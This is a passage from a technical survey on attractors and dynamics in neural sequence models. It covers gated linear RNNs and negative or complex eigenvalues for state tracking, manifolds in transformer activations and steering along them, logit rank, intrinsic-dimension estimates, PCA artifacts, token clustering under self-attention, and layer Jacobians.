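A layer with input-dependent gates can solve the flip-flop task for one channel without two attractors, by storing the sign of the last pulse in a single number. A positive pulse sets A = 0 and b = 1, a negative pulse sets A = 0 and b = −1, and all other inputs set A = 1 and b = 0. Between pulses, the layer behaves like an LSTM cell with its forget gate at 1, so it holds any value but does not correct errors.

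### Negative and complex eigenvalues

Some tasks require gates outside the range 0 to 1. One is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. On a string made only of 1s, the input is constant but the correct answer alternates at every step, so a layer whose state settles cannot produce it. A layer with A = 1 could count the 1s, but with finite precision it cannot count indefinitely. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proves that linear recurrent networks with finite precision and only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity. A single eigenvalue of −1 is enough to solve it, because the state can change sign at every 1 and stay unchanged at every 0.

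Parity is the simplest case of state tracking, in which a model has to follow a situation through a series of changes. A harder example is to follow objects that repeatedly swap places. DeltaNet, another linear recurrence, uses matrices of the form

A = I − βkkᵀ,

where k is a vector of length 1 that depends on the input. One eigenvalue is 1 − β and all the others are 1. Setting β = 1 erases whatever the state stores along k. If β can go up to 2, the eigenvalue can reach −1 and the matrix becomes a reflection. With two entries and k = (1, −1)/√2, this reflection swaps them. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), one DeltaNet layer can then track any series of swaps, while more complicated rearrangements take several layers. *DeltaProduct* instead multiplies several such matrices for each token, so that one update can perform more than one swap.

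Complex eigenvalues make the state rotate. A layer can count modulo 3, for example, by rotating the state 120 degrees at each token. State-space models before Mamba often had complex eigenvalues, but developers dropped them because they did not help with language modelling. *Mamba-3* (2026) brings them back to improve state tracking. Like an oscillator, a rotation stores a value in its phase, and no attractor corrects errors in that phase. If the learned angle were 119 degrees, the error would grow by one degree per token, and after 60 tokens the state would lie halfway between the right answer and a wrong one.

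*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, neither transformers nor S4 nor the original Mamba can track state in general. Newer designs with richer matrices, including DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, can. These designs are weak at recall because a state of fixed size cannot keep every detail of a long text.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, tested recall by giving small models 32 pairs of symbols and then asking for the partner of one symbol. Attention models with vectors of at least 32 numbers gave the right answer a probability of almost 100%. The best Mamba model reached 90%, with vectors of 256 numbers. To find where Mamba linked the two symbols of a pair, Arora and colleagues corrupted one symbol, then restored the original activations at selected places. The link formed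 in a short convolution, a component that mixes each token with the three before it, and the linear recurrence only retrieved the result. Mamba failed the task when the researchers shortened the convolution to a single token or removed it.

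## Low-dimensional manifolds in transformer activations

A hidden variable is a quantity that affects the text but never appears in it, such as the number of characters on the current line. A recurrent network has to carry information about earlier tokens in its state, whereas a transformer can attend to those tokens and recompute a hidden variable at every position. Transformer activations that encode these variables often lie on curves and surfaces that resemble the attractors of recurrent networks, but the resemblance alone does not show that they are attractors.

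### Recovering a hidden variable from the past

A single measurement often leaves the state of a system ambiguous. Suppose a swinging object passes through the positions 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, and then repeats. After 0.5 the next position can be −0.5 or 1, depending on the direction of movement, which we don't observe. The previous position resolves this, because

x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−1)

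holds at every step. Two successive positions therefore contain the same information as a position and a velocity.

A delay embedding extends this idea to the vector (x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−m+1)). Takens' theorem (1981) states that, under suitable conditions, enough delayed values of one variable give a smooth, one-to-one copy of the whole system's attractor. *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete, 2024) points out that the theorem does not specify which delays work best or how to deal with noise. Too few delays amplify the noise, and too many fold the copy into extra dimensions, which makes prediction harder.

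Ostrow and colleagues compared how well two architectures build such embeddings. They trained one-layer transformers and one-layer state-space models on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three variables with a two-lobed attractor. The models had to predict the next value of one variable from its noisy past. The researchers then tried to decode the other two variables from the output of the attention or recurrent layer. Decoding worked better for the state-space models even before training. The transformers started much worse but gradually approached them. The state-space models also predicted slightly better, though they were more sensitive to noise. Across networks, decoding quality and prediction quality had a correlation of 0.76.

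Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, also found that attention can act as a delay embedding when a one-layer transformer sees only part of a nonlinear system, provided that the context is long enough and the vectors are large enough. They also found that a single head with a linear output gives the weights on all past values the same sign, because attention weights are never negative. The swinging object requires weights of 1 and −1, and on systems of this kind such a head smooths the motion too much. Other parts of a full transformer layer can supply the minus sign.

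In these experiments, the attractor is a property of the system that produced the data. If the inputs stopped following the Lorenz equations, nothing in a one-layer transformer would keep its activations on the Lorenz attractor.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Often the past does not fully determine the hidden variable, so a model can at best assign a probability to each possibility. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers represent these probabilities. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move.

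One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Its three hidden states are "0 comes next", "1 comes next" and "a random digit comes next". A belief η is a row of three probabilities, one for each state, and a new token x changes it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. A reader who starts in the middle of the sequence has the belief (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Seeing a 1 changes this to (⅓, 0, ⅔), and a second 1 changes it to (1, 0, 0), so the next token must be 0.

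If the reader sees 1 and then 0, the belief is (½, ½, 0). The chance that the next token is 1 is then ½, the same as at the start, but the two beliefs lead to different predictions for later tokens. If the next token is 1, the chance of another 1 after it is ½ after "10" and only ⅓ from the start.

Mess3 is a process with three hidden states. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on this process and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its activations. They found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal. The match persisted when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs,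 the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

In a second process, many of the 36 beliefs give the same next-token probabilities, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its activations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). This structure was missing from the last layer and appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers.

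Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text, so the same test is harder to apply to a large language model. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson found 13 groups of features whose activations seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. Features that each respond to a different kind of context can produce the same shape without encoding any probabilities, so Levinson checked whether the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. It did for 5 of the 13 groups, either near the corners or in the interior, and for none of three random groups that had passed the same geometric screening.

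Steering gave a weaker result. Levinson pushed activations towards a corner and scored how often the text changed as expected. Random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and most real groups fell in the same range. Only one group, apparently for grammatical person, had both a predictive advantage and a steering score above that range (0.42), and the predictive advantage held only near the corners.

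### Counting characters on a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, computes and uses one hidden variable, the number of characters on the current line. In text with a fixed line width, the model needs this count to predict a line break when the next word does not fit. It has to infer the count from tokens, which vary in length.

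Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the residual stream in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie on a twisted one-dimensional curve, and six principal components account for 95% of their variance.

The curve separates nearby counts while keeping their vectors similar in length. A straight line would work poorly because keeping 150 positions distinguishable would require far longer vectors at one end than at the other, and normalization removes differences in length. Giving each count its own direction would use 150 dimensions.

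A curve also makes it easier to compare two counts. Suppose the model represents the character count and the line width as angles c and w on a circle. An attention head can rotate the count vector by a small angle δ before taking its dot product with the width vector. The result is cos(w − c − δ), which is largest when the count is δ short of the width. With plain numbers, the product would grow with both. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between count and width vectors is at most about 0.25, but after a head applies its query and key matrices, it is close to 1 for the right offset. Several such heads with different offsets together encode the number of characters left on the line.

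Several heads also produce the curve itself. Five heads in the first layer each produce output along an almost straight line, and the sum of these outputs is curved. Each head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This pattern gives a rough token count, which the head converts to characters at about four per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. These five heads estimate the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The heads recompute the estimate at every token, whereas a recurrent integrator would add each token's length to a stored total.

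Two interventions show that the model uses this curve. Removing the subspace that contains it greatly increased the prediction error where a line break came next, but had little effect elsewhere. In the second, the current line had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word was "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the one for a different count, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

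Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to disrupt the model's predictions. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in lists of code changes, where it marks positions. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary prose, these heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly.

### Moving along the manifold or straight across

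Researchers often steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which moves them in a straight line. If the activations lie on a curve, steering this way moves them off it. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama-3.2-1B, an old, small model from Meta. They gave it lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. As the distribution's mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve.

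Halfway along the straight line between the activations for 300 and 700, the predicted mean was about right but the spread was much too large. Following the curve kept the spread closer to its original value.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Weekdays and months formed closed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves. The model's output probabilities formed the same kinds of curve, because most of the probability on wrong answers went to neighbours of the right one.

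On a perfect circle of seven days, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, so it barely favours any day. In the experiment, moving along the curve shifted the probability from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order. Moving along the straight line made the probability jump between non-adjacent days, and in some tasks part of it went to unrelated words.

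Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. In the reverse test, they chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations lay closer to the original activation curve than a straight line did, as measured by R².

| Concept | Deviation of outputs, along the curve | Deviation of outputs, straight line | R² of activations found from outputs | R² of a straight line |
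|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The reverse test is not fully independent, because the researchers restricted the search to a subspace they had chosen by PCA of the original activations. The experiments still give good evidence that the curves matter for the output, but they do not show that activations move along the curves on their own. The model can answer a question about Thursday without its activations first passing through the points for Tuesday and Wednesday.

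Curved concepts may also be exceptions. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) use a simple geometric test in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*. If a concept is a direction that varies only in strength, its vector is parallel to the direction in which it varies. If the concept lies on a circle around the origin, the two are perpendicular. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the interpretable content was in the parallel components, except in tasks with known curved structure. However, Mackey and colleagues measured interpretability with a linear readout, which may favour linear components.

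*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a curve can be hard to notice because an autoencoder can split it among many features, each responding to only a short stretch. In Haiku, for example, ten features each cover part of the range of character counts.

### How many numbers summarize the past?

A model's outputs can also show how much it retains about earlier input. A transformer computes its next-token logits by multiplying its final vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, by a fixed matrix. A table of GPT-2 small's next-token logits therefore has rank at most 768 for any number of prompts, but this limit doesn't cover predictions of later tokens.

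*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the table to longer continuations. Each row is a beginning h, and each column pairs a continuation f with a possible next token z. The entry is the logit of z after h followed by f, minus the average logit over all tokens. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines a model as having logit rank d if every such table has rank at most d.

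Real models are only approximately low rank. Golowich and colleagues found that the i-th singular value of a table, which gives the size of its i-th component, falls roughly as i^(−α), with α slightly above ½ for most trained models. It was 0.536 for OLMo-7B, and 0.374 for the smaller OLMo-1B before training. If α is above ½, the sum of the squared singular values, i^(−2α), stays finite as the table grows, so a fixed rank can give any chosen accuracy. Otherwise, the rank needed for high accuracy grows with the table.

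The fixed rank can still be enormous. If the power law for OLMo-7B continued indefinitely, reaching 90% of the sum of squares would take a rank of about 4 × 10¹³. The measured approximations are stronger evidence. As the rank increased from 5 to 500, the error in the model's probabilities fell steadily, with a similar pattern for tables of different sizes. Golowich and colleagues also used weighted sums of the logits for other prompts to continue a new prompt for 15 tokens. The result was closer to the model's own predictions than an earlier training checkpoint was.

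They prove that a model has an exact logit rank of at most d if and only if we can write it as a recurrent network with d numbers in its state:

h(t) = A h(t−1), logits = B h(t).

Here A depends on the latest token and its position, and B depends on the position. A transformer could therefore behave exactly like a small recurrent network even though it has no such state inside. But the rank only gives the number of values in the state, not whether the dynamics are attracting. For example, with d = 1, the effect of past states shrinks if A is always 0.5 and grows if A is always 2.

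### Measuring intrinsic dimension

PCA gives a dimension for the flat space around a set of points. One common summary is the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along component i. If two components have equal variance and the rest have none, it equals 2, so an evenly sampled ring has a participation ratio of 2 although its intrinsic dimension is 1. In the Lorenz experiment, Ostrow and colleagues found 2.47 for one transformer and 1.29 for one state-space model, while the value for the original attractor was just under 2.

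Other methods estimate the intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. The TwoNN method uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/d, so an average of 0.5 indicates two dimensions and 0.05 indicates twenty.

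Such estimates become less reliable in higher dimensions. With d = 20, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about a million, so a sample of a few thousand points covers the set thinly and the estimate tends to be too low. The estimate also depends on scale, because at very short distances the method measures noise.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in six older models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It was only 1–3% of the number of entries in the activation vectors, which for GPT-2 small would be about 8 to 23 dimensions out of 768. This is much higher than the one dimension of the character-count curve, since ordinary text varies in many ways at once.

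Studies agree less on how the dimension changes across layers. Mabrok describes the pattern as an hourglass. Earlier studies of image networks found a "hunchback", in which the dimension rises and then falls, and later work found a similar rise and fall in transformers for proteins and images. Sarfati and colleagues counted the directions needed to read out the mean of the random numbers, and found that the count rose from layer to layer until it dropped at the last one. These studies used different models and data, and Sarfati and colleagues measured a different quantity, so the results do not establish a common pattern.

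The points also may not form a manifold in the strict sense. Mabrok notes that statistical tests have rejected the hypothesis that the input embeddings of language models form one. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

### Curves that PCA finds in random data

PCA can turn a completely random path into a smooth curve. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) demonstrates this with a walk of 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions. In so many dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular to each other, so the squared distance between two points of the walk grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. For distances of this kind, the principal components are slow waves. The position along component k after t of n steps is proportional to

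cos(πkt/n).

Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The path seems to turn around halfway, although no step of the walk was special. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns about such turning points in plots of how transformers change during training. It treats one trend as real only because separate measurements of the loss agree with it.

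A random walk also appears low-dimensional. Principal component k contains about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first six contain 91%. Six components accounted for 95% in the character-count study, so that percentage alone would hardly distinguish the count from a random walk. The interventions on the curve are much stronger evidence.

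A claim about a manifold therefore needs several controls:

1. *A simulated random walk.* It should have as many steps and dimensions as the data and go through the same analysis. If successive activations change smoothly, the simulation should be equally smooth.

2. *Shuffled data.* Linear regression can place 150 linearly independent vectors exactly on any drawing we choose. A good fit therefore means little unless it disappears when we shuffle the labels, as it did for Shai and colleagues.

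3. *Held-out variance.* We should find the components in one part of the data and report how much variance they explain in another. Whole documents should stay together, because neighbouring tokens have similar contexts.

4. *Untrained networks.* The input and the architecture can produce structure without any learning. Ostrow and colleagues show one untrained network of each type, and both had low-dimensional activations. The two lobes of the Lorenz attractor were already visible in the state-space model.

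5. *Causal intervention.* Changing the activations within the manifold's subspace should have a larger effect than an equal change elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues compared their subspace with random ones of the same size. Levinson's random groups show that a positive steering score is not enough without such a comparison.

### Why a representation manifold need not attract

A manifold that passes all these controls may still not be an attractor. Interventions show that the model uses the encoded variable, but a manifold is an attractor only if disturbed states return to it and stay there.

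Sarfati and colleagues use "attractor" in a looser sense. They gave Llama 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. The predicted mean soon moved to its new value, while the predicted spread first increased and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activations settled in two regions, which the researchers call attractors. But the model was receiving new numbers throughout, and the researchers did not push the activations out of either region to see whether they returned.

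A simple running average would settle in the same way:

h(t+1) = 0.9h(t) + 0.1x(t).

It would settle near 300 and then near 700, even though a contracting linear update like this one cannot store either value. The two regions in Llama could likewise reflect the two inputs.

The plotted points also leave out part of the state. When the numbers switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster to later switches, so the same predicted mean and spread could lead to different behaviour depending on earlier context.

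A return to the curve after a disturbance would not show that the curve is an attractor either. If someone changes the count vector at one token in Haiku, the counting heads can still compute a correct count at the next token from the earlier tokens, which have not changed. The activations would then return to the position on the curve given by the text, not to the nearest point. A ring attractor would keep the changed value. To show this kind of memory in a transformer, researchers would have to remove the tokens from which the model can recompute the variable, along with their keys and values, and find that the model keeps the changed value.

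## Tokens moving through the layers of a transformer

Attention averages information across tokens, which makes them more alike. Enough layers might therefore move all tokens to the same point, which would be an attractor of the dynamics across layers. Mathematicians have proved that this happens in a simplified model. The evidence from trained language models is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

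### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet introduced the model in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023). Each token is a particle whose position x_i is a vector of length 1, so all tokens lie on a sphere. The layer number becomes a continuous time t, and token i moves according to

dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j w_ij x_j), with w_ij = exp(β x_i·x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i·x_k).

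As in the Hopfield update, the weights w_ij are larger for more similar vectors, and β sets how sharply they increase with similarity. P_i removes the part of the average that points along x_i, which keeps the token on the sphere. This step takes the place of normalization.

The model has a single attention head and no feed-forward layers. Its query, key and value matrices are identity matrices in every layer, and its depth is unlimited. Every token can attend to every other token, including later ones.

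A rough calculation for GPT-2 small suggests that β = 8 is a realistic value in the model, although trained heads vary. Each head's queries and keys have 64 entries. If the entries have a typical size of 1, two identical vectors have a dot product of about 64, which attention divides by √64 to give about 8.

Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, collects what mathematicians have proved. For any β ≥ 0 and almost every starting arrangement, all tokens eventually meet at a single point. The exceptions include two tokens exactly opposite each other, which stay where they are. The proof relies on the energy

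E = Σ_ij exp(β x_i·x_j),

which the motion can only increase. (Hopfield's energy only decreases, but that is a difference of sign convention.) The tokens therefore settle into a stationary arrangement. Every such arrangement except the single cluster is unstable, so almost no starting point leads there.

The point where the tokens meet depends on where they start, and a cluster anywhere on the sphere is a fixed point. The single-cluster arrangements therefore form a continuous attractor in the shape of a sphere. This attractor can store one direction, but not the differences between the tokens. A language model in this state would make the same prediction at every position. Researchers call this rank collapse, because an array of identical vectors has rank one. Farid cites an earlier result that stacks of attention layers alone lose rank doubly exponentially with depth, so the number of digits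 to which the tokens agree grows exponentially.

### How clusters can last

Two tokens on a circle are enough to see how long the collapse can take. If the angle between them is δ, each moves towards the other, and the angle closes at the rate

2e^(β cos δ) sin δ / (e^β + e^(β cos δ)).

| | β = 1 | β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rate at 10 degrees (radians per unit of time) | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Closing rate at 90 degrees | 0.54 | 0.00025 |
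| Time to close from 90 degrees to 1 degree | 5 | 470 |

With β = 9, when two tokens are 90 degrees apart, each gives almost all of its attention to itself, so they barely move. After 400 units of time the angle between them is still about 76 degrees, but within another 70 units it falls below 1 degree. If we count one layer as one unit of time, a 48-layer transformer would end with the tokens still more than 89 degrees apart.

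Nearby tokens merge quickly for either value of β. If four tokens start as two tight pairs 90 degrees apart, with β = 9 each pair merges long before the pairs approach each other. The result is a metastable state with two clusters.

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that such states exist for any number of clusters. Their theorem assumes that the n tokens start in groups that are narrow compared with the distances between them. A number ε measures the width of the groups, and α is the largest cosine between tokens of different groups if each group spreads to twice the value of ε. The theorem requires

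1 − α − 8ε > (1/β) ln(2n²/ε).

The tokens in each group then nearly merge, and the groups stay in place for a time of at least

(ε/n) e^((1 − α)β).

For example, if four tokens form two groups at right angles, with each token within about 3 degrees of its group's centre (ε = 0.0015), the condition requires β to be about 12 or more. For β = 20, the groups last at least 8,000 units of time. The theorem is conservative, since the two-token calculation already gives a long-lived state at β = 9. Many tokens placed at random on a circle rarely satisfy the condition, but simulations still show lasting clusters. In one simulation with five tokens and β = 4, two clusters formed by time 9 and lasted until about time 356.

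When β is very large, the closest pair of clusters merges while the others barely move. The next pair takes much longer to merge. A plot of the energy against time looks like a staircase, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps.

The theorems about infinite depth and the theorem about clusters are compatible but have different implications for real models. A transformer has at most about a hundred layers, so if it behaves like the model at large β, its tokens are still in a few clusters at the last layer. This is useful because separate clusters can keep different kinds of token apart.

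### Normalization, long texts and the causal mask

The model puts each vector back on the sphere after every step. GPT and Llama models normalize before attention instead, so the vectors in the residual stream can keep growing. Once the tokens are nearly aligned, each unit of time adds about 1 to the length of every vector, so at time t the length is about t. The output then turns the vector only 1/t as far. If g is 1 minus the cosine between two tokens, we get

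dg/dt = −2g on the sphere, and dg/dt = −2g/t with growing vectors.

One solution falls as e^(−2t) and the other as 1/t². Between t = 1 and t = 12, g shrinks by a factor of about 3.6 billion in the first case and 144 in the second. Rigollet says this supports the common view that normalizing before attention makes better use of depth.

A long text flattens the attention weights. Suppose β = 8 and every pair of tokens has a cosine of 0.5. With 10 tokens, each token puts 86% of its attention weight on itself. With 1,000 tokens, it puts only 5% on itself, so all tokens receive nearly the same average. Some long-context models, including Qwen, therefore increase β with the logarithm of the number of tokens n. According to Rigollet, if β = γ ln n and every pair has the cosine ρ, the outputs of one attention layer become identical as n grows when γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), and keep the cosine ρ when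 γ is above this threshold. For ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 tokens, the threshold corresponds to a β of about 14.

The energy argument fails under a causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, because one token can then pull another without being pulled back. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) uses a different proof, which takes the tokens in order. The first token can attend only to itself, so it never moves, and all later tokens almost always converge to its position. The proof works for any query and key matrices but still requires the value matrix to be the identity.

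Other value matrices can give other results. Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that if the value matrix has a single largest eigenvalue that is positive, the tokens gather at two opposite points. If the largest eigenvalue is negative, tokens repel each other and form loose clouds. The researchers found some repelling heads in ALBERT, an older language model, so attention in a trained model does not always pull tokens together.

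Long-lived clusters also appear under the causal mask. In a simulation of 200 tokens on a circle with β = 64, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and hardly moved until at least time 500. Seven is close to the number expected from estimates Rigollet reports for the model without a mask, where the number of clusters grows roughly as √β.

### Attention that never settles

Without a mask, the energy argument on the sphere requires the value matrix to be symmetric and equal to QᵀK, the product of the query and key matrices. Training does not enforce this condition. In *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, Mireles James (2026) studies what can happen when it doesn't hold, mostly with three tokens on an ellipse.

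Tokens can merge into a single cluster and still keep moving. Suppose they lie on a circle and the value matrix has complex eigenvalues a ± iκ. Mireles James proves that the merged cluster then travels around the circle forever, with a period of 2π/κ, and that it attracts nearby arrangements if a is positive. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) has eigenvalues 1 ± i. The cluster then follows a limit cycle with a period of about 6.3 units of time, and small differences between the tokens shrink to 0.2% of their size on each trip.

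For other matrices, simulations gave strong evidence of chaos. Mireles James also coupled small systems into larger ones with several heads and masks. In a system of 60 tokens, 26 of the 40 computed Lyapunov exponents were above 0.01.

These results rely on most of the same idealizations as the clustering theorems: continuous time, unlimited depth, the same matrices throughout and no feedforward networks between attention steps. The matrices were chosen by hand rather than learned. A Lyapunov exponent of 0.01 takes 100 units of time to enlarge a difference 2.7-fold, so chaos this weak would hardly show in an ordinary transformer. The study mainly shows that clustering to a fixed point depends on special matrices and does not follow from attention itself.

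### Do trained models cluster?

Rigollet shows that in one trained model, ALBERT XLarge, the cosines between token vectors move steadily towards 1 from the input to the last layer shown, as the theory predicts. But ALBERT applies the same weights at every layer, as looped transformers do, so it fits the theory's assumption of constant matrices unusually well.

Farid used 20 prompts to compare trained GPT-2 with a version that has random weights. The comparison used the order parameter, which is the length of the average of all token vectors in a layer after each is scaled to length 1. It is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if many vectors point in unrelated directions.

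With random weights, the order parameter rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the particle model predicts. In the trained model, it was already 0.81 before the first layer, so attention cannot have caused this initial alignment. It then stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, and the trained layers did not merge the tokens.

An order parameter of 0.80 is also far from collapse, since it corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.63, or an angle of about 51 degrees. Tokens can reach this value by sharing one large component. If each vector is the sum of a common part and an individual part perpendicular to all the others, the common part has to be only 1.3 times as long as the individual part. Trained models have a few very large activations that are nearly the same for every input, so the order parameter could be high even though the tokens differ in everything else.

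Farid suggests that the learned matrices and the small networks oppose clustering, but has not tested this. Repeating the measurement after subtracting each layer's average vector would show whether anything besides the common part converges. For now, the particle model describes untrained GPT-2 much better than trained GPT-2.

### Trajectories through the residual stream

Researchers have also followed one token at a time. An early example is *Lines of Thought* (2025), which, in Farid's summary, found that trajectories stay close to a low-dimensional manifold. As with other manifolds found by PCA, this does not show that the manifold attracts them.

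Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages in Llama 3.1 8B. They took recordings at 64 points, before and after attention in each of the 32 layers. Individual entries of the residual stream changed smoothly, with correlations above 0.8 between neighbouring points, and the changes between points became larger in later layers.

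They then plotted each entry's value against its rate of change from layer to layer. The curves made 10.7 turns on average, and about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. Fernando and Guitchounts compare these turns to unstable periodic orbits. But any quantity that rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because it rises while its rate of change is positive and falls while the rate is negative. The shuffled control shows that the order of the layers matters, but it doesn't show that the model has a periodic orbit.

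Their most relevant experiment tested whether the state returned after being perturbed. They replaced the activations at one layer with points from a grid in the plane of the first two principal components, then followed the trajectories through the next layers. The trajectories moved back towards the original one after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far from it after changes at layer 0 or 31.

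Such a return is informative because the residual stream carries any disturbance forward unless later layers cancel it. However, the experiment used a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." It therefore doesn't show whether the return was to this prompt's own trajectory or to a path that all prompts share. The replacements were also drastic, keeping only two of 4,096 coordinates and setting the rest to their average. Small disturbances on many prompts would test stability better.

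### What the layer Jacobians show

The Jacobian of a layer describes the effect of such small pushes. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 passages. It also analyses OLMo before training, which shows what the architecture produces without training.

About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex, which means that the layers rotate the residual stream as well as stretching or shrinking it. This percentage alone is weak evidence that the model learned to rotate the stream, because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% are complex.

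In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17–30% of the Jacobians' eigenvalues had an absolute value above 1, so most directions contracted. This fits the earlier finding that the model recovered best from changes in the middle layers. Towards the final layers, the Jacobians became more nearly symmetric, mainly because the part that passes the old vector on unchanged made up more of the total.

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all layers to see how a disturbance at the input reaches the output. They measured the effective rank of this product, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the effect. In Llama it was 6.7, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. In OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to 42 after, so training produces much of this narrowing.

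A low effective rank can come from growth as well as contraction. If five directions grow 100-fold and the other 4,091 keep their size, the effective rank is about 11, even though no difference has shrunk. With a single-point attractor, by contrast, differences in every direction must eventually shrink.

Farid's measurements on Pythia, a family of small open models, show that differences between inputs grow in at least one direction, so two inputs that differ along it do not converge. In the 12-layer version, the average layer of the untrained model stretched its most sensitive direction 1.8 times more than the residual stream as a whole. After training, the factor was 8.8. The most sensitive directions of successive layers did not line up, so the whole stack stretched differences much less, by at most about 1.8 times per layer. Over 12 layers, that still compounds to a factor of about 1,000,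 part of which reflects the general growth of the vectors.

Farid treated all 16 tokens of a context together as the state, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token through the layers alone, so attention could not use information from other tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts's Jacobians therefore describe how a layer acts on one vector and cannot show whether tokens attract each other.

### Do prompts on one subject reach an attractor?

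Activations from different prompts can also converge. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for questions about *The Lord of the Rings* end up close together at layer 24, away from those for questions about *Star Wars*. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* calls the average activation of such a group its attractor.

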